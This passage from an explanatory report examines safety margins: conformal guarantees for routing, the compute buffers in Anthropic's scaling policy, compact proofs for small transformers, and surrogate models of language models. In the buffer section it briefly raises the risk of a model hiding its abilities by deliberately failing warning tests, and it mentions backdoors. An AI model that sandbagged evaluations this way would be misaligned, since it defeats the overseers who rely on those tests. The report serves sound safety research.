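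Suppose the true violation rate is 21 percent at every threshold, so none should pass. A threshold that routes 11 calibration examples passes if none is a violation, which has a 7.5 percent chance. A threshold that routes 18 examples passes if at most one is a violation, which has an 8.3 percent chance. The chance that at least one of these two thresholds passes is 11.7 percent. This already exceeds the permitted 10 percent, and the program can try up to 300 thresholds.

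Jung and colleagues use a valid search that starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure. The search can end immediately, because a threshold that routes fewer than 11 examples can't pass at α = 0.2 even without a violation. Balaji therefore starts at a larger size, fixed before looking at the calibration data. Gogulapati (2026) uses another valid search in *ShiftGuard*, dividing the permitted chance of error among all 315 rules under consideration, which leaves 0.016 percent for each.

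A rule with this correction can still accept most answers. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5 percent error target, Gogulapati's best rule accepted 85 percent of an image classifier's answers. The correction rejects more answers when data are scarce. Balaji tested programs that predict whether a language model's reasoning is correct, using 67 to 158 calibration problems. With the target error rate set at three quarters of the model's usual rate, the corrected method accepted 5 percent of answers on average, and the search from a fixed starting size accepted 16 percent.

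### What a limit on the share leaves open

Even a valid guarantee doesn't show that the tree is reliable on a particular input. If the gate routes 1,000 inputs and up to 200 may be violations, all 200 could belong to one kind of input on which the tree always fails. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A user who cares about a known subgroup can calibrate on it separately if there are enough examples from it.

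A violation can also be any size. At a tolerance of 1, a degradation of 1.1 counts the same as one of 50. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, limit average harm instead, provided the user can name a largest possible harm and scale harms from 0 to 1. They distinguish average harm per trusted prediction from average harm over all predictions. If a hospital trusts 10 of 1,000 predictions and each of the 10 causes harm of 0.5, the average is 0.5 per trusted prediction but only 0.005 over all 1,000. Limiting the average over all predictions controls total harm but still allows every trusted prediction to be bad.

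The guarantee also fails if someone chooses inputs for their high scores. Balaji had two language models produce 32 answers per problem and kept the one a checking program rated highest. In one case, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. It rose in three of the four main combinations of model and checking program and stayed level in the fourth.

### From an average error to a tail bound

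Researchers usually report fidelity as an average, which gives a weaker guarantee of the same kind. Suppose the average difference between a surrogate and its original is *m*, and a share *q* of inputs have differences of at least *a*. Those inputs alone contribute at least *q* × *a* to the average, and no difference is negative, so *q* × *a* ≤ *m* and

*q* ≤ *m*/*a*.

Markov's inequality implies that a surrogate with outputs between 0 and 1 and an average error of 0.01 can be wrong by 0.5 or more on at most 0.01/0.5 = 2 percent of inputs, or 20,000 in a million. This limit can't be improved without more information, because a surrogate that is wrong by exactly 0.5 on 2 percent of inputs and perfect on the rest has an average error of 0.01.

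R² gives a somewhat stronger limit because it is based on squared errors. If R² is 0.99 and the original's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with an error of 0.5 or more is then at most 0.0004/0.5² = 0.0016, or 1,600 in a million.

Both calculations assume that the average is exact for the inputs the surrogate will receive. Researchers estimate it from a sample, which can miss rare errors. If a large error occurs on 1 input in 10,000, a test on 1,000 inputs has a 90 percent chance of containing none.

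Counting large errors often gives a tighter limit on how often they occur than the average error does. If none of 300 random test inputs has an error of 0.5 or more, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the rate of such errors is 7,600 in a million, with 90 percent confidence.

### Harms that add up and harms that don't

How useful these limits are depends on the harm a bad prediction causes. In the main experiment, one might lead someone to train a neural network with poor settings and waste computer time. Bai and Jin's example is drug screening, where a false lead wastes laboratory work. A company can add up such losses and compare them with the savings from the surrogate. If 20,000 bad predictions in a million cost $10 each, the loss is $200,000, and the surrogate may still be worth using.

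If one failure is enough to cause a disaster, the number of uses matters more than the average. At a violation rate of 0.0076, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent uses is 54 percent. To keep that chance below 1 percent over a million uses, the rate has to be about 1 in 100 million. Showing that the rate is this low with 90 percent confidence would take about 230 million calibration examples without a violation. For such harms, a worst-case bound over all inputs is far more useful than a larger calibration set.

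### When the data shift

Balaji calibrated thresholds on school mathematics problems and applied them to other reasoning tasks. Errors among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task's usual error rate was above the target, and in none of the cases where it was below. The accepted answers were barely more reliable than the rest, so the threshold no longer did much to screen out errors.

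Several recent methods keep a guarantee when the input distribution shifts by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose the tree violates the tolerance on 5 percent of routine cases and 30 percent of unusual ones. If 80 percent of the routed calibration cases are routine, the violation rate in calibration is 10 percent. If only half of the routed cases in use are routine, the rate in use is 17.5 percent. Weighting each routine calibration case by 0.5/0.8 and each unusual one by 0.5/0.2 raises the calibration estimate to the correct 17.5 percent.

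This works only if the rates of 5 and 30 percent stay the same and the new mix is known. Bai and Jin prove their guarantee for a finite sample when the weights are exact, but only in the limit of ever larger samples when the weights are estimated. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), whose guarantee stays valid as calibration data accumulate, also takes the weights as given. When some weights are large, a few examples dominate the result, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that more calibration data may be needed. A kind of input that never appears in the calibration set can't be given any weight.

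*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a user who knows only that no weight exceeds some maximum can certify both a low error rate and a minimum share of inputs handled. It proves that in some cases no valid method can do this reliably, however much data it has. The paper's practical method assumes that the weights are constant within groups of inputs fixed in advance. In 1,024 simulated set-ups, a version with exact weights issued certificates in 583 and the version that had to estimate them did so in 8, with no false certificates from either.

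Other work assumes a limit on how far the data can shift. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) calculates the worst case over every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, train the model to be less sensitive to shift. On six datasets, they reduced the gap between target and actual reliability to as little as 3.2 percent.

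The effect of such a limit is easiest to see with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that if the shift is at most ρ by this measure, the permitted failure probability rises by ρ. A shift of 0.01 raises a failure probability of 10 percent to 11 percent, which hardly matters, but it raises 1 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000. A guarantee against rare failures is therefore much more sensitive to shift, and the calibration data contain no information about how large a future shift will be.

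## Compute buffers in Anthropic's scaling policy

A company that develops AI models knows that its test data will go out of date, because it intends each new model to be more capable than the last. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tried to allow for this with a numerical margin. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed to get a warning while a model's "effective compute" was still a factor of six below the amount that would give it a dangerous level of ability, but the company dropped that number about a year later.

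The policy grouped safeguards into levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A capability threshold is the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In 2023, a model would cross the next threshold if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Crossing the threshold means that the existing safeguards are too weak, but it does no harm in itself, unlike overloading a steel bar. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model crossed the threshold before better safeguards were ready.

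### Why a test can miss an ability

A language model's test score depends on how the testers use it. A model trained to be harmless may refuse a dangerous task it could do. Anthropic assumed that a thief could remove this training with fine-tuning, a short round of further training, for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. It therefore counted an ability as present if the model showed it immediately or after improvements, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools, that cost less than 1 percent of the original training.

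Testers can't try every possible improvement, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could determine the true upper limit of a model's abilities. In 2024, Anthropic admitted in its log of policy updates that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. Tests run partway through training can also miss abilities that appear only after the final stages of training.

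Anthropic allowed for some of this with a low pass mark. It listed five sample tasks related to self-replication, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the warning if it passed at least half of the tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds in 10 percent of its independent attempts at every task. Its chance of passing any one task is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and its chance of passing at least three of the five is 77 percent. If it succeeds in only 5 percent of attempts, the chance of a warning falls to 32 percent. The test can catch a model long before it is reliable at these tasks, but may also miss such a model. Anthropic said it chose the 50 percent mark to implement the buffer, but the policy contains no calculation linking that mark to a factor of six.

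### A buffer of six and tests at every factor of four

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute also accounts for better training methods. The 2023 policy defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without those improvements. If a company uses 100 units of compute to train a model that would have taken 300 with the old methods, the model's effective compute is 300. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from measures of a model's performance, such as its average error in predicting text.

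Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Serious tests take time, so a model could cross a threshold before they were finished. Anthropic therefore aimed for a sixfold buffer, larger than the fourfold testing interval, so that training could continue safely during the tests. It gave no other reason for choosing six.

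Suppose the warning tests trigger at 1 unit of effective compute and the model becomes dangerous at 6. In the worst case, the company tests a model just below 1 unit and gets no warning. The next test comes at 4 units and triggers. Effective compute can then grow by only a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before the model is dangerous. If the first 4 units took 60 days of training at a steady rate, the model will reach 6 units after another 30 days.

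The factor of 1.5 also has to cover errors in measuring effective compute. If each doubling of compute lowers the average prediction error by 3 percent, six times the compute lowers it by only 7.6 percent. An error of 2 percent in the fitted trend would then put the estimate of effective compute off by a factor of about 1.6, which is more than the 1.5 available.

A better way of using the model can have the same effect. If someone discovers a prompting method that improves performance as much as doubling compute would, the model at 4 units performs like one at 8 and is past the threshold. If the test had fallen at exactly 1 unit, the same discovery would have raised the model only to the equivalent of 2. The protection the buffer gives against such discoveries therefore depends partly on when the tests take place.

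A later version of the policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing and threefold from better algorithms. At that rate, growth uses up a factor of 1.5 in 2.2 months and a factor of six in nearly 10. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and use up the factor of 1.5 in about a month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026), but adds that much of the confidential evidence has several plausible interpretations.

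### How the number disappeared

| Version | When Anthropic tests or reports | Required distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every 4× in effective compute, and every three months | Aim of 6× in effective compute |
| 2.0 (October 2024) and 2.2 (May 2025) | At 4× in effective compute, or after six months of other improvements | "Sufficiently" far, with no number |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models | None; an argument about risk instead |

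Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the buffer with a requirement that Anthropic show a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. If Anthropic could not show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This rule is conservative because unresolved doubt leads to stronger safeguards. The policy also included unquantified "headroom" in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it after the tests, and added informal forecasts of how later models would score.

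Anthropic said the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed, though a precise buffer remained a goal. According to its log, the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the factor of six, and Anthropic had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

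Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It measured the interval in calendar time because it could not express improvements in prompting or fine-tuning as an amount of compute. If those techniques improve twice as fast, twice as much progress goes untested in six months.

Anthropic also changed how it planned to measure effective compute, using performance on data from relevant fields such as coding and science. This measure is closer to the abilities of concern than general text prediction, but the company called the method an open research question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept this definition and both triggers. It also let the Responsible Scaling Officer order a step smaller than fourfold for a model just below a threshold.

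In 2024, Anthropic also changed one of the original thresholds. It decided that the level of self-replication ability it had specified did not require stronger safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing. If that judgement was right, the original threshold had been too low, so the factor of six left a larger margin before real danger than Anthropic had intended.

### Thresholds that are hard to locate

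In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stopped using a fixed increase in compute to trigger tests. It called for arguments that the risks were low, because Anthropic could not specify in advance which tests would show this conclusively. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it, so it had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

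In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But passing did not show that they were dangerous, because making a weapon requires more than answering questions. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. At ninefold growth a year, a ten-month trial would use up a sixfold buffer even if it started at the first warning.

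The threshold for automated AI research has been difficult to define, let alone measure. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would cross it by compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant faster progress. Anthropic revised the threshold again in July, in version 3.4 (2026). The threshold now does not count as crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level.

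METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this uncertain. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company told investors the next day that it had met the threshold. The two statements don't contradict each other, because the second rested on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. But a company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can't measure how far it is from that threshold.

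Version 3.4 also contains a weaker commitment to pause. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures, and otherwise leaves the decision to its own judgement. The company announced a pause on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The 2023 commitment had covered training as well as release.

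### Whether a ratio of compute measures danger

The buffer was a margin in effective compute, which does not measure danger, just as keff does not measure how much water would make a vessel critical. We can judge how much safety a factor of six provides only if we know how quickly dangerous abilities grow with compute.

Suppose a dangerous task has 50 steps and a warning task has 20. The model has to get every step right, and it fails each one 10 percent of the time, independently. It completes the warning task in 12 percent of attempts, which gives it a 73 percent chance of passing at least once in ten tries. It completes the dangerous task in 0.5 percent of attempts, so the warning probably comes in time.

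Suppose the company then trains a model with six times the effective compute. If this halves the failure rate per step to 5 percent, the new model completes the dangerous task in 8 percent of attempts. If it cuts the failure rate to a sixth, the model completes the task in 43 percent of attempts. Anthropic expected that a model with a 10 percent success rate could easily be improved, and the first model is just below that level while the second is far above it. The same test and factor of six therefore give adequate warning in the first case but not in the second.

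There is still a good argument for a fixed buffer, which requires the company to look for easier abilities that precede the dangerous ones and to stop while it has time to act. Anthropic also specified in 2023 what it would do after each possible result. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access and consider deleting the model. Rules like these are harder to reinterpret when a valuable model is nearly finished, although Anthropic could change them with its board's approval and eventually did.

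The main weakness is the lack of evidence for the number. The aircraft factor of 1.5 also came from experience rather than theory, but engineers had seen many aircraft fly safely with it and could break a wing to check. Nobody could estimate the distance between the warning and the danger in the same way, because there was no record of models crossing dangerous thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale, which would make past models a poor guide to that distance.

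If the true distance were only a factor of three, a model tested just below 1 unit would be dangerous at 3, before the next test at 4. Testing at every doubling, which the 2023 policy suggested for more dangerous models, would catch it at 2 and leave a factor of 1.5. More frequent tests reduce the reliance on an uncertain buffer, provided the tests are quick enough and the model doesn't hide its abilities. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a more advanced model might do so, and a model that deliberately fails the warning tests could pass through any buffer unnoticed.

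## Proofs about small transformers and the error of an explanation

Anthropic couldn't calculate how large its compute buffer needed to be, because nobody knew how far the warning was from the danger. For a very small network, researchers can calculate the necessary margin from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this for small versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They worked out from the weights how each network solves a simple task, used that explanation as a surrogate for the network, and proved limits on how far the network could depart from it.

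### A network that finds the largest number

Each network takes four numbers between 0 and 63 and is trained to identify the largest. It scores every number from 0 to 63, and its answer is the number with the highest score. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, or starting points, using less than 2.5 percent of the inputs for each. On average, the networks answer 99.92 percent of all inputs correctly.

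The networks have a single attention head, a component that gives each number in the input a weight and passes on a weighted average of information about the numbers. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 39. The head then raises the output scores of the numbers it attended to. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output also have small effects.

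In the surrogate, attention depends only on a number's size, and the head copies what it attends to. This explanation looks almost perfect in ordinary tests. When Gross and colleagues deleted the effect of order on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. But such a test only shows what happens when the unexplained part is zero. A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts take their most harmful possible values, an approach Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation".

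### How large a lead has to be

The surrogate's answer is reliable if its highest score leads by enough. Write *sᵢ* for the surrogate's score for answer *i* and *fᵢ* for the network's, and suppose the two never differ by more than *e*. If *a* is the surrogate's top answer and *b* is any other, then *f*ₐ is at least *s*ₐ − *e* and *f*_b is at most *s*_b + *e*, so

*f*ₐ − *f*_b ≥ (*s*ₐ − *s*_b) − 2*e*.

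If *a* leads by more than 2*e* in the surrogate, the network must also choose *a*. The margin is 2*e* because both scores can be wrong, in opposite directions. For the electronics cabinet, a margin of *e* was enough because the failure threshold was fixed.

Suppose *e* is 1, and for the input 12, 40, 39, 5 the surrogate gives 40 a score of 9.0, 39 a score of 6.5, and everything else a lower score. The network's score for 40 is at least 8.0 and its score for 39 is at most 7.5, so it must answer 40. If the surrogate gives 39 a score of 7.5 instead, the lead is only 1.5, and the network's scores could be 8.0 for 40 and 8.5 for 39. The network may well still answer 40, but the proof has to count this input as wrong, so the accuracy it establishes is a lower bound.

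The rule requires a larger lead than necessary when errors tend to be in the same direction. If the surrogate's scores for 39 and 40 are both 1 too high, the lead is still correct. The lead only has to exceed the largest difference between two errors on the same input, which is never more than 2*e*. Gross and colleagues therefore bound these differences directly where they can.

In the most closely studied network, the correct answer typically leads by at least 7 when the head attends only to the largest number. A number one less than the largest gets about a third as much attention, and in the worst case it can shift the output toward a wrong answer by about 13, which is more than the lead. For a number three less than the largest, the worst case is only about 1.1. Some of the shorter proofs therefore count an input as correct only if it has a large enough gap below its largest number, which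 leaves out about 6.9 percent of inputs.

### Checking one worst case for a whole group

The simplest proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. For inputs of 20 numbers, it would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model, GPT-3.

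A shorter proof groups the inputs. Take the input 5, 12, 40, 20. Because the head passes on a weighted average, a mixture of 5 and 12 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 20 and 12, 12, 40, 20, in every order that keeps 20 last, it is also right on 5, 12, 40, 20. That leaves about 179,000 cases, and the proof assumes the most harmful order in each. It is called the "cubic" proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

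Even shorter proofs, called "sub-cubic", bound parts of the network separately, which can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part adds *y* to the correct answer's lead and another subtracts the same *y*, which is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but the parts' separate minimums are 0 and −10, so the proof allows for a loss of 10 that can't happen. Gross and colleagues reduce this overestimate by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the minimum, so that the two cancel. In the table, this step doubles the proven accuracy for about the same computation.

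| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The study compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was higher for networks whose attention was closer to the surrogate's. This closeness accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bound in the type of proof with the clearest trend. Even so, a surrogate that passes the usual tests almost perfectly can support a proof that guarantees only 70 percent accuracy.

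The cubic proof also works for longer inputs. On another 604 networks, it proved average accuracies of 94.1 percent for five numbers, 91.4 percent for ten and 88.4 percent for twenty, in under two minutes.

These bounds don't depend on a calibration sample, unlike the guarantees for routing inputs to a decision tree. If some inputs become more common, an analyst can recalculate the bound by giving their groups more weight. But the proof gives no guarantee for the groups it counted as wrong, so it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately chooses inputs from them. It also assumes the network's arithmetic is exact, whereas computers round numbers, a gap that Gross and colleagues left to future work.

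### How small allowances add up

The network calculates its attention scores by multiplying four matrices, or tables of numbers. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into a simple pattern and a remainder that looks like noise. In the network they examined most closely, the four remainders together change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. The next number up scores about 7 higher, so the error is at most about a quarter of that difference and hardly matters.

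Calculating the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out all four remainders, which a short proof has to avoid. The allowance grows quickly when the proof uses methods that take less computation.

| How the proof bounds the error | Allowance in attention score |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders and measure the differences | 1.85 |
| Multiply them and double the largest entry (the 2*e* rule) | 2.0 |
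| Multiply only some of them and bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Bound each one separately | 97 |

With an allowance of 97, the proof can establish that the head attends most to the largest number only for inputs in which every smaller number is at least 14 lower. About 40 percent of inputs meet this condition. Across the 151 networks, replacing the better partial methods with separate bounds reduced the proven accuracy from 67.5 to 31.6 percent.

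Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". The remainders have no known pattern that could be used to prove briefly that they mostly cancel, so the proof must assume they reinforce each other. In such a small network, anyone who doubts the allowance can check it by multiplying the matrices. The many layers of a large network can't be multiplied together like this because there are other operations between them.

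*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for errors that pass through many layers. Let *δₗ* be the new error that the surrogate makes at layer *l*, and let *Kₗ* be the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference in its input. The total error after layer *l* is then bounded by

*εₗ* ≤ *Kₗ* × *εₗ*₋₁ + *δₗ*.

If every *K* is 1, the total allowance after *N* layers is the sum *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + … + *δ_N*. If the *K*s are larger, each *δ* is multiplied by the *K* of every later layer before it is added.

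Suppose each layer adds an error of up to 0.1, the final error applies directly to the output scores, and the correct answer leads by 3. The total error allowance must then stay below 1.5, by the 2*e* rule.

| Layers | Allowance if *K* = 1 | Allowance if *K* = 1.5 | Typical error if errors are independent and *K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 26 | 0.35 |
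| 24 | 2.4 | 3,400 | 0.49 |

If *K* is 1, the lead is large enough for 12 layers but not for 24. If *K* is 1.5, the lead is too small even for six layers. The last column takes 0.1 as the standard deviation of each layer's error, which makes a lead of 3 look comfortable even with 24 layers. But a proof can't use that column unless it also shows that the errors are independent.

### When a bound becomes an estimate

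The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, released alongside the paper, calls the notion of proof "too strict". A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, even when the interactions are incidental to the behaviour in question, and it can be extremely hard to show that there is no harmful pattern among them. ARC compares this difficulty to that of proving that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which mathematicians had not managed to do even though the digits look random.

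ARC proposes "heuristic explanations" instead. These give a best guess, on the assumption that the unexplained parts have no pattern until someone points one out. For π, the best guess is that one digit in ten is a zero. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, wrote an estimator for the networks that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors that the proof bounds, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

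ARC illustrates the method with a circuit that has eight on-off inputs and always outputs TRUE. The last gate outputs TRUE if either half of the circuit does. Someone who notices only this gate and treats the two halves as independent coin flips would estimate that the output is TRUE 75 percent of the time. Noticing a partial pattern in the wiring raises the estimate to 78 percent. Noticing the full pattern raises it to 100 percent, because one half always outputs the opposite of the other.

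ARC compares such explanations by adding two amounts of surprise, measured in bits. One is the number of coincidences the explanation relies on, and the other is how surprising the behaviour remains once the explanation is known. With no explanation, the circuit's 256 correct outputs are as surprising as 256 coin flips that all come up heads, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing the last gate reduces the total to about 107 bits, and noticing the full pattern reduces it to 23.

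A heuristic estimate of this kind can understate or overstate the risk, whereas a valid bound can only overstate it. Suppose a system does something dangerous only if 20 internal checks all fail, and each fails half the time. If the checks are independent, the probability is about one in a million. If they all depend on the same input, and so always fail together, it is one in two. A heuristic estimate that assumes independence would stay at one in a million until somebody noticed the shared input. A worst-case bound would allow for it, but might be too pessimistic to use. The safety case for Sizewell B also relied on failures being independent.

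The small transformers provide some evidence about how far to trust such an assumption. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random numbers of similar size and remeasured the largest difference in attention score, which averaged 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher, so even a margin of three standard deviations would have been too small. They suspect that training tolerates larger errors for larger numbers, because the runner-up is then usually further behind. The mistake is harmless here, where one step corresponds to a difference of 7, but it shows that apparent noise can contain a pattern.

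Someone could still add a margin to a heuristic estimate, but its size would have to come from a record of how wrong such estimates have been, like the 744 tests behind the shear formula. A handful of toy networks provides little evidence of that kind. Rare events are harder still, because an explanation of average performance may leave out their causes. In reply to a reader, ARC suggested first finding an explanation of the network's overall performance and then adjusting it to focus on the rare event. ARC also expected to have to build explanations during training, partly to account for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours deliberately put into a network.

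ARC's objection is persuasive for large networks, because the allowances grow so fast even in a tiny one. But the alternative ARC proposes gives up the main advantage of a proof, which is that nobody has to judge whether the unexplained parts are harmless.

### How far the bounds have scaled

Conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) list the growth of errors with the number of layers as an open problem. They suggest fine-tuning, sampling and heuristic arguments as ways to deal with compounding errors.

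Some later work used proofs mainly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a proof tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound and a more efficient proof. Wilson Wu and colleagues confirmed part of this in 2025 for networks that learned group operations, an algebraic task. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, their more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

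Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a general method based on a crosscoder, a surrogate that describes the activity in all of a network's layers with one list of features. The main test case was a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories.

In this recipe, part of the error arises where several features affect the same neuron. A common type of neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If one feature contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron outputs 1. Treating the features separately gives 3 from the first and 0 from the second, for a total of 3. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and makes an allowance for the rest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for 30 percent of the total contribution on average, so the allowance is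 large. A training penalty on the other features raised this share to 60 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 80 percent increased reconstruction error by 20 percent.

The resulting bounds are informative for one layer of the type that processes each word separately, but they are vacuous for the whole model, meaning they rule out nothing. The recipe also does not fully handle attention.

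Software for checking neural networks has been applied to somewhat larger models, one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, mainly study GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each layer, they define a continuous set of internal states that covers reworded versions of a sentence. The software proves an upper limit on the surrogate's error over this set, and a separate search looks for the largest error it can find, so the true worst-case error lies between the two figures.

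For one type of surrogate, the proven limit on error at layer 1 is below 1 for each number in the internal state. Rewording a sentence can change the model's own state by about as much. Both figures rise in later layers, so the surrogates themselves get worse there, and looser proofs can't fully explain the increase. Retraining one surrogate with the proof in mind reduced its proven limit at layer 6 by about 90 percent. Like the crosscoder penalty, this retraining changed the surrogate to make its error easier to bound.

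*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers provable guarantees for identifying circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, but Ladner and Althoff say it is limited to vision models.

Ladner and Althoff propose covering a whole language model by linking the layers' proofs together. Every state that one layer can produce would have to lie inside the set checked for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the checked set was still about five times too small. Enlarging it would include more states on which the surrogate might be wrong, which could raise the limit on its error. The next layer might then need a larger set as well.

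## What a margin could be applied to in a language model's surrogate

Nobody can yet prove useful bounds for a whole language model, so researchers usually replace parts of the model with readable ones and measure how closely the resulting surrogate imitates the original. A company might study the surrogate and conclude that it contains no mechanism for deceiving users. To argue that the original is therefore safe, with a margin for the surrogate's errors, the company would need a quantity to apply the margin to.

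### Replacing layers with readable features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

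Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs of two Anthropic models with a "cross-layer transcoder". This is a set of millions of features, most of which correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a request for an acronym. Each feature looks for one pattern in the model's internal state at one layer. If the pattern is strong enough, the feature adds its own contribution to the MLP output at that layer and at later ones. At layer 3, for example, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output is

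*W*₁₃*a*₁ + *W*₂₃*a*₂ + *W*₃₃*a*₃,

where *a*₁ lists how active the features of layer 1 are, and *W*₁₃ holds what each of them contributes at layer 3. Training reduces the difference between this estimate and the real output, and penalises having many features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the larger of the two models, about 235 of 30 million features are active on an average token.

Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes two ways researchers use the transcoder. One is a full replacement model, which uses the transcoder's estimate in place of every MLP. For the smaller, 18-layer Anthropic model, the full replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy tokens by counting only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

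Researchers build a local replacement model for a single prompt. It keeps attention fixed at the original model's values on that prompt and adds the transcoder's errors back in as "error terms". Its output matches the original's exactly because the error terms correct any difference. Nobody knows what these terms compute, and researchers have to run the original again to get them for another prompt. In one published example, error terms accounted for 39 percent of the influence on the output.

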